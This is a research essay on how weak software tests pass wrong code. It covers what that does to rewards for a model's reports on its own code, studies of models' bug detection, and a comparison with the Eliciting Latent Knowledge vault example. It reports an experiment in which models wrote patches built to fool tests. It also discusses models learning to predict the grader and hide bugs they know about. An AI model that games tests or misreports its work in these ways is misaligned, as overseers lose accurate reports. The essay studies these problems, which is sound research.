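*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-bench Verified by writing more tests, some aimed at code that the existing tests never ran and others at deliberately flawed variants of the fix. The new tests covered about half of the 500 tasks and rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the 30 best agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The rejection rate is well above the 7.6% that Yao and colleagues found on the same benchmark, but Yao's team tested a newer model and discarded tests that went beyond the task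 description.

These audits all examine ordinary attempts to solve a task. Rajan also tested what happens when a model tries to fool the tests. The model saw the issue, the main tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and had to write patches that passed without solving the issue. A model succeeded on a task if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix on some input. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, or 32.0% when it did not see the fix. Counting only inputs stated in the issue lowers Sonnet 4's rate from 22.4% to 8.2% and Sonnet 5.5's from 57.8% to 21.8%. In a smaller trial on R2E-Gym, Sonnet 4 succeeded on between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

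These figures are shares of tasks that an attacker can exploit, so they don't convert into a miss rate. But they show that the same tests become weaker as the model gets stronger, which fits the argument in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves.

### Competitive programming

In programming contests, the problem statement specifies the valid outputs, and contest websites can judge any submission. So researchers can check a set of tests by comparing its results with the website's verdicts.

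He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a procedure called HARDTESTGEN to build HardTests, a collection of 26,600 problems with new tests. A language model writes some small inputs directly and writes programs that generate larger ones, including inputs designed to break plausible solutions that are wrong or too slow. Human-written solutions supply the expected outputs, and the procedure keeps those outputs only if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. He, Choi and colleagues then compared the tests' verdicts with those of official tests or the contest sites.

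The improvement was largest on hard problems. In the hardest group, 82% of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed TACO, an older set of tests, were wrong, compared with 44% of those that passed HardTests. For GPT-4o's programs, the shares were 37% and 18%. The TACO tests were the same for both models, so the gap between 82% and 37% comes entirely from differences in their programs.

The advantage disappeared for programs written by people. Across all difficulty levels, 21% of the programs that passed HardTests were wrong, compared with 19% for TACO, although HardTests rejected far fewer correct programs (7% against 19%). He et al. explain that weaker programmers, including small models, more often write code that gives the right answers but runs too slowly, which large inputs expose.

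In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) directly measured the miss rate, the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests, using contest solutions already labelled right or wrong. In a sample of 257 problems, generated tests reduced the miss rate from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the number of problems with a miss rate above 5% fell from 81 to 27. So extra tests can remove about three quarters of the misses when the task is fully specified and many known solutions exist.

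### Adding tests to SWE-Gym

Tests for repository tasks have proved harder to strengthen. Zhang and colleagues turned their counterexamples into new tests, a step they call hardening. They kept a test only if the false positive failed it and the original code, the reference fix, and every other previously passing patch not counted as a false positive passed it. This left 493 tests on 143 of the 512 tasks.

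The new tests rejected 264 of the 484 false positives found in the audit (55%). They did worse on patches from later training runs, rejecting about 22 of the 87 false positives (25%) in a sample of 300 passing patches. Of the rest, about 45 belonged to tasks that had no new tests, and 20 passed the new tests. If the new tests catch a quarter of the false positives in the earlier example, about 10 wrong programs out of 63 still pass, and the miss rate falls from 21% to about 15%.

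The procedure worked worst on the tasks with the weakest tests. It produced no usable test for 81 tasks that had false positives, usually because the reference fix was the only correct patch that passed, which left no other correct patch to show that a new test was fair. In the pydantic task, the five counterexamples gave five tests, but Zhang and colleagues discarded four for rejecting patches on which the two models disagreed. The remaining test caught one false positive. At least two thirds of the wrong programs on that task still pass, and a yes-or-no reward still favours answering "works" for a program that the model has correctly judged to be broken. In the pandas task, by contrast, the new tests caught all five false positives.

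Zhang and colleagues then trained the 9-billion-parameter model on the hardened tasks, in three runs, and compared it with the same model trained on the original tests. Both versions solved 62.6% of 397 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, the version trained on hardened tasks scored 57.3% and the other scored 56.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training on the hardened tasks barely taught the model to avoid the bugs the new tests check for. In the two runs that allowed a comparison, it passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the other version would have.

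The unchanged scores are weak evidence that false positives are harmless. The held-out benchmarks also accept wrong patches, so a model that wrote fewer of them might score no higher, and the new tests covered barely a quarter of the training tasks. Other results are mixed. Rajan cites a comparison on short Python problems in which weak tests changed held-out scores by only 0.20 points. Zhang and colleagues mention a larger project that strengthened the tests of 4,889 tasks and reported a gain, though from single runs. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a small model trained on contest problems scored 39.4% with HardTests and 37.0% with the older tests, on only 105 problems. All of these experiments rewarded models for writing code, so they leave open whether better tests would make a model's reports about its code more honest.

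### Stronger tests as a remedy for self-assessment labels

When stronger tests lower the miss rate m, the extra Brier loss for a stated probability falls more than proportionally, because it depends on m². Cutting m by three quarters, as Chambon and colleagues did, removes more than nine tenths of that loss for a known bug. Cutting it from 21% to 15%, as in SWE-Gym, removes a little under half. For a yes-or-no verdict on a known bug, new tests help only if they lower m from above one half to below it, as they did in the pandas task.

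The cost of stronger tests depends on whether someone writes them before or after seeing the program. HardTests cost $0.23 per problem in model fees, given solutions known to be correct. The SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task. Human repair takes more effort, and Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan also reports that a model attacking 100 tasks sampled from the new version could still get a wrong patch accepted on 23 of them.

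Developers pay these costs once per task, but tests written in advance miss most of the wrong submissions that Yao and colleagues found. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, Yu and colleagues' method caught only 9.9% of the submissions that the full audit judged wrong. Tests that Yao and colleagues' agent wrote from the task alone caught 13.4%. Many bugs depend on how a particular program works, so a test writer who has not seen the program has little reason to look for them.

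Auditing every program is expensive, at about $9 per passing submission based on the costs that Yao and colleagues report. One of the SWE-Gym training runs graded about 10,000 programs, and more than half passed, so the same audit would add roughly $50,000 to a small experiment. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that audits up to three submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It caught 72% of the submissions that the full audit had judged wrong, at 15% of the cost. But the full audit had found no fault with about half of the submissions that the cheaper version rejected. The two often disagreed because the task description was unclear.

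Stronger tests can also reject correct code. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. Running each new test on the reference fix catches these, but a test that the fix passes may still require an incidental detail of that fix. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and revised or removed them before their main evaluation. Chambon and colleagues found that, on 134 of their 257 problems, the stricter tests rejected some solutions labelled correct, though some of those labels may have been wrong.

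A low miss rate alone therefore doesn't prove that tests are good. *CodeContests+* (2025) describes a check of an older collection, CodeContests, against 1.72 million labelled submissions to 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests caught at least 90% of wrong submissions but also rejected at least 90% of correct ones. Many test inputs were invalid, and the grader accepted only one answer to problems with several correct ones.

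Rearranging the earlier formula for the chance of passing shows how the two kinds of error trade off in self-assessment:

P(pass) − c = (1 − c)m − cr

As before, r is the chance that the tests reject correct code. Suppose new tests halve m from 0.2 to 0.1 but raise r from 0 to 0.05. For a program that is probably broken, with c = 0.05, the gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.09. For a program that is probably fine, with c = 0.9, the gap goes from 0.02 to −0.035, so the reward now favours slightly too little confidence. That may suit a developer who mainly wants to hear about bugs, as long as r stays small.

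Stronger tests leave fewer bugs that a model can gain by hiding, but if the model can tell which bugs the tests will miss, it gains as much as before from hiding each one. Language models wrote most of the new tests described here, so a bug that the test writer can't demonstrate stays unlabelled, even if the model that wrote the code could supply a counterexample.

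## Whether a model can tell that its passing code is broken

A model can lose reward for honestly reporting a bug only if it has noticed the bug. Some wrong programs that pass the tests contain bugs the model never noticed, and a model that calls such a program correct is mistaken but honest. It is hard to measure how often models notice these bugs, partly because most researchers who have tried used test results as the ground truth.

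### Unnoticed bugs, vague doubts and known failures

A model that leaves the century rule out of the leap-year function may not notice anything wrong. It may have a vague doubt, perhaps because it recalls that the rule has an exception but not what it is. Or it may be able to name an input, such as 1900, on which the function fails. The table gives each case an illustrative probability, assuming a miss rate of 0.6 and tests that never reject correct code.

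| What the model has noticed | Its estimate that the code is correct (c) | P(pass) | Extra Brier loss for reporting c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| A vague doubt | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| A failing input | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The extra loss is (1 − c)²m², so a model that has noticed nothing gives up almost no reward by being honest. Only the doubt and the known failure produce honest reports that the reward can punish to any real extent. (Knowledge here means what a model can report when asked. The literature on latent knowledge uses the word more broadly.)

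A model's doubts about its code are informative only if it doubts broken programs more than working ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 review its own attempts at programming tasks partway through and estimate the chance of success. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by nearly as much on attempts that failed as on those that succeeded, so the growing doubt carried almost no information about which attempts would fail.

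A failing input is much stronger evidence, because anyone can run it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes Claude Haiku reviewing a faulty greatest common divisor function. The model traced the call for 35 and 21, showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same two numbers, and fixed it by moving one argument.

### Judging programs that have already passed

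The most direct evidence comes from an exploratory part of Zhang's July 2026 paper, which is mainly about training small models on weak tests. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, each wrote four solutions to 378 short Python exercises from MBPP. The original collection has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. DeepSeek wrote 1,442 solutions that passed the original tests, of which 217 failed the extra ones. MiMo wrote 1,285 that passed the original tests, of which 175 failed the extra ones. Zhang counted these failures as false positives and asked each model to estimate the chance that each of its passing solutions would pass.

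The result is an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen false positive as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen correct program, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a model that is far too confident about everything can still have a high AUC.

DeepSeek scored 0.617 on its own false positives and MiMo 0.639. Both scores are slightly better than guessing, with 95% intervals that start at 0.555 and 0.590. The same models did far better on false positives from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang also tested GPT-5.6 in a single session.

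| Judge | DeepSeek's solutions | MiMo's solutions | Small model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.617 | 0.591 | 0.894 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.592 | 0.639 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.959 |

The two kinds of programs differ in more than their author, so the comparison doesn't establish that models cannot detect their own mistakes. A small model probably makes cruder mistakes, which any reader would find easier to spot. The labels differ too, because Zhang checked the small model's false positives and kept those that were really wrong, but reports no such check for the two larger models' programs.

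The extra tests have bugs of their own. One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. Its reference solution is faulty, so 48 of the 102 extra tests expect wrong answers. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 instead of 1. A model that solves this exercise correctly, and says so, appears to have missed a bug. When Zhang audited the false positives that one small model produced during training, only 48% were definitely wrong. The rest included correct code that faulty tests rejected, reasonable readings of unclear descriptions, and programs that were merely slow.

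The effect on the AUC is easy to estimate. Let w be the share of programs labelled correct that are wrong, and v the share of programs labelled wrong that are correct. If a judge rates mislabelled programs like others of their true kind, then

measured AUC − 0.5 = (true AUC − 0.5)(1 − w − v)

If v were 52% for the larger models too, and w were zero, the true scores would be about 0.75 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for MiMo. MiMo's score would then be about the same as its score on the small model's programs. The real v is unknown, but errors in the extra tests lower the measured scores, so 0.617 and 0.639 probably understate how well these models can tell that their own code is broken.

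Zhang also had each model judge the other's solutions, so that both could be compared on the same programs. MiMo scored 0.025 lower than DeepSeek on DeepSeek's solutions, and DeepSeek scored 0.048 lower than MiMo on MiMo's. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The test therefore gives no sign that a model judges its own code worse than another model does, but it doesn't rule this out, because one model may be better at judging code in general, which could hide a weakness in judging its own. Zhang calls the question "unresolved". There was also no sign that either model favored its own code when told who had written it.

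Much of this modest signal may have nothing to do with finding bugs. DeepSeek had false positives on 65 exercises, and on 47 of them every passing solution was a false positive. This leaves 85% of its false positives with no correct solution to the same exercise for comparison. For MiMo, the share is 78%. A model can rank these false positives well by recognizing exercises that are vaguely worded or easy to get wrong, without noticing anything about a particular program. When every solution to an exercise fails the extra tests, the tests may also be faulty. On the few exercises with both correct solutions and false positives, DeepSeek scored 0.685 and MiMo scored 0.431, which is worse than guessing, but these scores are based on only 33 and 39 false positives.

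A yes-or-no reward depends on how often the model would call its code "broken". If an estimate below a 50% chance of passing counts as that warning, DeepSeek flagged 64 of its 217 false positives (29%) and 14% of its other passing solutions. MiMo flagged 10% and 3%, respectively. If the original tests supplied the labels, all 239 of DeepSeek's warnings would count as errors, although the extra tests support 64 of them (27%). The extra tests also support 17 of MiMo's 54 warnings. The reward would therefore penalize some honest reports, but on these exercises the models missed most of their false positives. Zhang asked for a probability, not a failing input, so the figures can't show how many of DeepSeek's 64 supported warnings were vague doubts.

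### Overconfidence about finished work

Other researchers compare programs that pass the tests with programs that fail them. This comparison shows whether a model recognizes bugs that the tests catch, which is only indirect evidence of whether it recognizes bugs that the tests miss.

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. After a model attempted a task, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could read the code but not run it.

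| Model | Average estimate | Patches that passed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The models were far too confident and could barely tell good patches from bad ones. They did slightly better when they estimated their chances before seeing any patch, with AUCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, though with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers are reassured by seeing a plausible patch. In one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading the finished patch, which failed.

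When the reviewer was asked to look for bugs, the share of failing patches that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45% across the three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell just as much on good patches as on bad ones. The other two models' confidence fell further on bad patches, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In one case, the reviewer gave a patch 85% in an ordinary review but 25% when asked to look for bugs, explaining that a later function would still leave the new field out of the response. The patch did fail. Models may therefore miss some bugs because they aren't looking for them, rather than because they can't recognize them.

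Patches were counted as correct if they passed the tests. If 29% of the passing patches were wrong, as in the SWE-bench Pro audit by Yao and colleagues, only about 25% of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches were correct, and its average estimate was 48 points too high instead of 38. Wrong patches that pass therefore make overconfidence look smaller than it is. Correct patches that fail make it look larger, and SWE-bench Pro had many faulty tasks. But for the overconfidence to disappear entirely, between 47% and 71% of the rejected patches, depending on the model, would have to be correct. Bad labels can't explain such low AUCs either. By the formula above, a perfect judge would score 1 − (w + v)/2, so with w at 29%, more than half of the rejected patches would have to be correct to lower that score to 0.58.

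The same errors can make an honest report look like a mistake. Kaddour and colleagues found that 11% of the estimates for passing patches were below 30%, and they count these as underconfident. Some may have been accurate warnings about bugs that the tests missed. When all the estimates are averaged, however, these errors make models look less overconfident than they are.

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* describes an experiment in which five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, accepted or rejected finished implementations without being told who had written them. They were right 53% of the time. Hidden tests supplied the labels here too, but even if a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, the models' true accuracy would be only 56%. In another part of the experiment, agents were told only that their work had failed verification,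 and they repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one round. They could fix these bugs but had not noticed them on their own.

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* that somewhat older models were overconfident across 36,000 generated programs. The models' estimates of whether their code worked were less reliable than their estimates of whether it was secure. The study used unit tests to decide whether the code worked, so bugs the tests missed would again hide some of the overconfidence.

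### Rating a patch in the same conversation

A model's verdict also depends on where in the conversation the program appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate how correct they were. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible wrong patches would be common. The model rated its patch either in the same response or in its next turn. In the baseline, it rated the same patch in a fresh conversation, as if a user had supplied it.

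The AUC was 0.99 in the fresh conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. Ratings rose mostly for patches that failed. In a related experiment with insecure patches, ratings were inflated when the conversation showed the patch as the model's own earlier output, but simply telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. If a self-assessment reward requires the verdict straight after the program, a model may therefore report fewer of its bugs than it could find in a fresh conversation.

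The score of 0.99 is so far above those of Kaddour and colleagues that neither result can be treated as typical of code review. It is also suspiciously high, given that the labels came from the SWE-bench tests. If 7.6% of the passing patches were wrong, the share that Yao and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, a judge that recognized every bug would score at most 0.96, because it would rate some passing patches as broken. Unless these patches contained unusually few missed bugs, a higher score means that the ratings agree with the tests even where the tests are wrong. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the model to give 9 or 10 to a patch that "should pass all tests robustly", which partly asked it to predict the test results.

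### Reading correctness from internal states

A model might have information about a bug that it doesn't put into its answer. Campos and colleagues looked for such information in two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. As a model reads or writes a program, it computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, that it uses to produce its next word. Campos and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the model's own solutions to contest problems in Python, C++ and Java would pass their tests.

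On new problems in the language it was trained on, the probe reached an average AUC of 0.89 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.85 for gpt-oss. The probability that each model gave to the answer "yes, this is correct" had an AUC of only 0.76 and 0.70. This gap suggests that the models' hidden states contain information about correctness that their answers don't reflect. It is weaker evidence for Qwen3-Coder, because a probe given that model's hidden states before it had written any code also reached 0.89. No bug existed yet, so the probe must have been recognizing problems that the model tends to get wrong.

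Comparing only solutions to the same problem removes this effect. With that comparison, the AUC for Qwen3-Coder fell to 0.55, close to guessing. For gpt-oss it was 0.77, which suggests that this model does represent something about the particular program. But the AUC for gpt-oss fell to 0.61 when Campos and colleagues applied the probe to a programming language it hadn't been trained on.

Tests supplied the labels here as well, so their errors affect both what the probe learned and how its accuracy was measured. If gpt-oss represents a bug that the tests miss, the probe is still trained to classify that program as a success. A probe trained this way looks for signs that a program will pass, and could learn to predict the grader. Finding out whether hidden states reveal false positives would require labels from much stronger tests.

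For false positives from two small models, Zhang measured the probability that each model assigned to its own program. After matching programs by length, the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. This probability is a cruder signal than hidden states, but the result fits the simplest explanation, that small models mostly don't detect these bugs.

### False alarms that turn out to be real bugs

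*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models judging code also often reject correct code, and do so more often when the instructions ask them to explain the problem and propose a fix. If so, many of a model's bug reports would be false, and a reward that discouraged bug reports would do little harm.

Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six current models, using the original programs and instructions. When asked to explain and fix, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. Farrag then checked the labels and found that the original test code for MBPP defined its checks but never ran them, so even a badly broken program could pass. Farrag ran the programs on stronger tests, removed those with doubtful labels, and looked for counterexamples to every remaining program that was labelled correct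 but that a model had rejected. The counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs.

With corrected labels, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix, and 3.7% when asked only for a verdict. Real bugs don't account for all of the fall from 20.3%, because Farrag also stopped counting repeated programs more than once. But a reward based on the original labels would have penalized a model for accurately reporting any of those 79 defects.

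In the same experiment, the models missed only about 1% of the programs with deliberately planted bugs. When they correctly rejected one, their explanation identified the planted bug 99.5% of the time, according to other models that judged the explanations. This suggests that on small tasks current models can often explain exactly what is wrong. But the programs were short, were written by someone else, and had bugs that the tests catch, so these results are weak evidence about a model's own false positives in a large project.

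### Whether overconfidence is the larger problem

One could object that penalizing accurate bug reports is the wrong error to worry about. When their code doesn't work, today's models mostly claim that it does, and much of that code fails even weak tests. For every program that fails, a self-assessment reward based on those tests would push models toward accurate reports. On this view, it matters little that an accurate report occasionally loses reward.

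The numbers support the objection for now. In the earlier SWE-Gym example, 50 of 100 programs fail the tests and another 13 pass despite being wrong. If the model recognizes 29% of those 13, as DeepSeek did on MBPP, the reward penalizes about four accurate reports, but it can also correct up to 50 false claims of success.

The balance changes as models improve, because better models fail fewer tests. Suppose 90 of 100 programs pass, and the share of passing programs that are wrong halves from 26% to 13%. Then about 12 wrong programs pass and only 10 programs fail. If the model can now recognize 80% of the wrong programs that pass, the reward penalizes nine or ten accurate reports, about as many as there are failing programs to learn from.

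It is uncertain whether models will get that good at recognizing their own bugs. Farrag's results and GPT-5.6's higher scores on MBPP suggest that stronger models find more bugs, though GPT-5.6 had already reviewed part of Zhang's project, which may have given it an advantage. But stronger models also write bugs that are harder to find, and all three judges did worse on the larger models' programs than on the small model's. The 53% accuracy in BOBA is a reason not to assume that models' ability to find bugs will keep pace with the difficulty of the bugs they write.

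The two problems also share a cause and a treatment. A developer who wants to reduce overconfidence will probably train the model on test results, since those are the easiest labels to get. At first, this mostly teaches the model to report failures it previously reported as successes. As it improves, the model will be right in a larger share of its remaining disagreements with the tests.

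## Comparison with the human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the general problem of training a model to report what it knows when its grader knows less. Its main example is about guarding a diamond. Most of it applies to code, but the differences affect how serious the problem is and what a developer can do about it.

### The vault and the two reporters

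An AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system compares many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

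Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine although the diamond is gone. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage without computing what would happen to the camera, so its calculations must contain that information. To extract it, the owners add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

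The simplest way to train the reporter is to use cases that people understand. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people supply the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would answer all these training questions correctly.

The direct translator restates what the predictor has computed in human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe. People are right about the easy cases, so the two reporters give the same answers there. When nobody could detect a theft from the footage, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is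 still there. Owners who use a human simulator to choose between plans are therefore still choosing by how good the footage looks.

Both reporters fit the training answers equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) compares the outcome to a coin flip. Which reporter training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, meaning which solutions it tends to find when several fit the data. Most of the work by Christiano and colleagues is about this problem.

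### Systematic errors break the tie

The tie exists only if the labels have no systematic errors. For example, if the labeler always mistakes one kind of glass copy for the diamond, the label will be "still there" when a thief leaves such a copy. The human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches the label, while the direct translator answers truthfully and loses reward. In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues conclude that any systematic error lets the human simulator score better than the direct translator. Random errors don't give it this advantage.

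"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" allows for some errors if the training method already leans towards honesty. It estimates that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach the honest reporter, training can tolerate errors as long as they occur in well under 1 in 10,000 examples.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their idealized agents always give the answer with the highest expected reward. If the evaluator makes errors that such an agent can learn, the agent is certain to generalize in an undesirable way. They also prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to simulate the evaluation, and the proof doesn't require the evaluator to be human.

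### The same parts in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the vault built from short Python programs. A list represents the vault, and a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code on it. Print statements then check, for example, whether the word "Diamond" appears in a text description of the list. A program can remove the diamond and overwrite the function that produces the description, so it always outputs "Diamond". The task is to train a classifier that detects whether the diamond is there, using only the results of the checks as labels on the harder programs. Simple training methods may instead teach the classifier to predict whether all the checks will succeed.

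In the harder part of Roger and colleagues' training data, one in five of the programs that satisfy every check has lost the diamond, which is close to SWE-Gym's 26%. But the programs they wrote fool the checks by interfering with them or leaving a decoy, whereas a test suite can miss a bug just because nobody tested the input that triggers it.

The table matches the parts of the vault with those of a self-assessment task.

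| Vault | Code |
|---|---|
| The sequence of actions | The program |
| The footage | The program's output on the tested inputs |
| The person who labels the answers | The hidden tests |
| The diamond is in the vault | The program is correct |
| A theft that the footage doesn't show | A bug that no test triggers |
| What the predictor has worked out | What the model has worked out about its program |
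| The reporter | The model's verdict on its program |
| The human simulator | A model that predicts the grader |

If the training data contained only a function with the full century rule and one that returns true for every year, a direct translator and a model that predicts the grader would both be right every time, because the tests grade those functions correctly. They would give different answers about a function that checks only divisibility by 4. The direct translator would report the problem with 1900 if the model had noticed it, but the model that predicts the grader would answer that the function works, because it passes the four tests.

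If the developer adds 1900 to the tests, the function fails and both reporters call it broken. But a function that returns true for years divisible by 4 and not by 100 passes all five tests and is wrong for 2000, so the reporters disagree about that function instead.

Christiano and colleagues consider a similar improvement to their labels. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the answers. The operator knows about tricks that an observer would overlook, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer loses reward. They object that training may then produce a reporter that simulates a better-informed person, which still fails on tricks that no person would understand. Likewise, a model trained on stronger tests may still learn to predict the grader, although the developer benefits because the bugs it hides are rarer.

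### Differences that make the code case easier

A developer can add an input to a test suite months after training and learn something new about code the model wrote earlier. The owners of the vault can likewise install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even when every sensor has failed. The audits of SWE-Gym and SWE-bench found their false positives by adding tests later. Later tests also allow a direct experiment on whether a model resembles the human simulator or the direct translator. The developer trains the model on weak tests, holds out stronger ones, and checks what the model reports about programs that pass the weak tests but fail the strong ones.

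A person can also usually understand the bug. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a predictor that reasons in concepts people don't share, because its reasoning would be hard to translate. They imagine an attack on the vault that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. People can understand the leap-year bug without such translation, since anyone can look up whether 1900 was a leap year. People can also see the evidence. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its laser measurements to a person who can see the numbers but can't interpret them. A large program is a milder case, because a developer could work out what any part does but rarely has time to check it all.

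For the same reasons, it is easier to establish what a code model knows. To show that a reporter has failed, Christiano and colleagues require that the model understands the question, its answer is clearly wrong, and it knows the answer is wrong. The last condition is hard to check in the vault example. With code, a developer can ask the model separately what the function returns for 1900 and whether 1900 was a leap year. If the model answers "true" and "no" but still reports that the function is correct for every year, it has the information but isn't using it in its report.

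Perfect labels would help more here than in the vault example. In principle, they would only make honest reporting score as well as predicting the grader, so the model could still learn to predict the grader. But if the grader were right about every program, including the difficult ones, those predictions would also be honest reports. The human simulator is dangerous because it learns from cases easy enough for a person to judge, then reproduces that person's mistakes on harder ones. The corresponding risk in code is that a model trained on short functions with thorough tests later reports on large projects as if their usual thin tests were going to grade it. A developer can reduce that risk by including large projects with strong tests in the training data, where such tests can be written.

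### Differences that make the code case harder

Labels from weak tests are much worse than the ones Christiano and colleagues had in mind. They suggest that error rates as low as one in a billion may be achievable with enough care, and they use 1 in 10,000 to illustrate a tolerable rate. In the earlier SWE-Gym example, 13 of 100 programs are wrong and pass, which is more than a thousand times that tolerable rate. A direct translator is penalized only for bugs the model has noticed, but even if the model recognizes just four of the 13, the rate is still 400 times too high. With weak tests, the wrong reporter scores strictly better than the direct translator, whereas in the vault with perfect labels it only ties.

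Tests are also easier to simulate than people. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would break the tie in favor of the direct translator. They consider penalizing complexity, because simulating a person requires a model of everything that person believes, and penalizing computing time, because working through those beliefs is slow. For each penalty, they find a counterexample in which the direct translator is more complex or slower than the human simulator. Later proposals met similar objections. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters for more varied answers, but the human simulator can earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers.

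For code, either penalty could easily favour the wrong reporter. Predicting the results of three short tests requires working out what the program does with a few ordinary inputs, while judging whether the program is correct requires considering all possible inputs. Pressure to answer quickly therefore favours checking only the ordinary ones. Predicting the tests loses this advantage if the model found the bug while writing the program, because it then only has to recall the bug.

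Often the code model won't have found the bug. The predictor in the vault example must represent the theft, since it couldn't predict the faked footage otherwise, but a model can write the short leap-year rule without considering 1900. A direct translator would then report that the function works, just like a model that predicts the grader. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator's problem in the vault example is its ability rather than its motives. A reporter that learns to work out answers by itself from questions people can answer won't be able to answer much harder ones, however honest it is. Making a code model honest would likewise reveal only the bugs it has found.

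The model also wrote the program it reports on, which could help because it may have information about possible bugs that the finished code doesn't show. But Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their own failing patches more favourably in the conversation where they wrote them. Singh and colleagues also warn that a jointly trained model can write programs that are easy to rate. A reporter that answers questions about someone else's plans can't make its own task easier this way.

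Finally, Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Whether a disputed program is correct is often less clear, as in the DeepSWE audit. For example, whether a function that crashes on an empty list is broken depends on what calls it. On such programs, a disagreement between the model and the tests doesn't show that either is wrong.

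### Whether imperfect labels rule out honesty

Christiano and colleagues consider labelling errors the easier part of the problem and leave them to an appendix. They see several promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, such as having an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong, but no comparable way to control inductive bias. They also argue that the training method should come first. Simple training may produce the human simulator even with perfect labels, so researchers will have to change the method anyway, and they can't tell how clean the labels must be until they know the new method. If that method favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it will still do so with a few errors.

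This order makes sense for researchers who want a method that works in the worst case. It is less helpful to a developer who is training a model on test results today, because Christiano and colleagues accept that inductive bias makes no difference once there are too many errors. However, their optimism about fixing labels fits code better than most subjects, because a developer can prove that a label is wrong with a single input.

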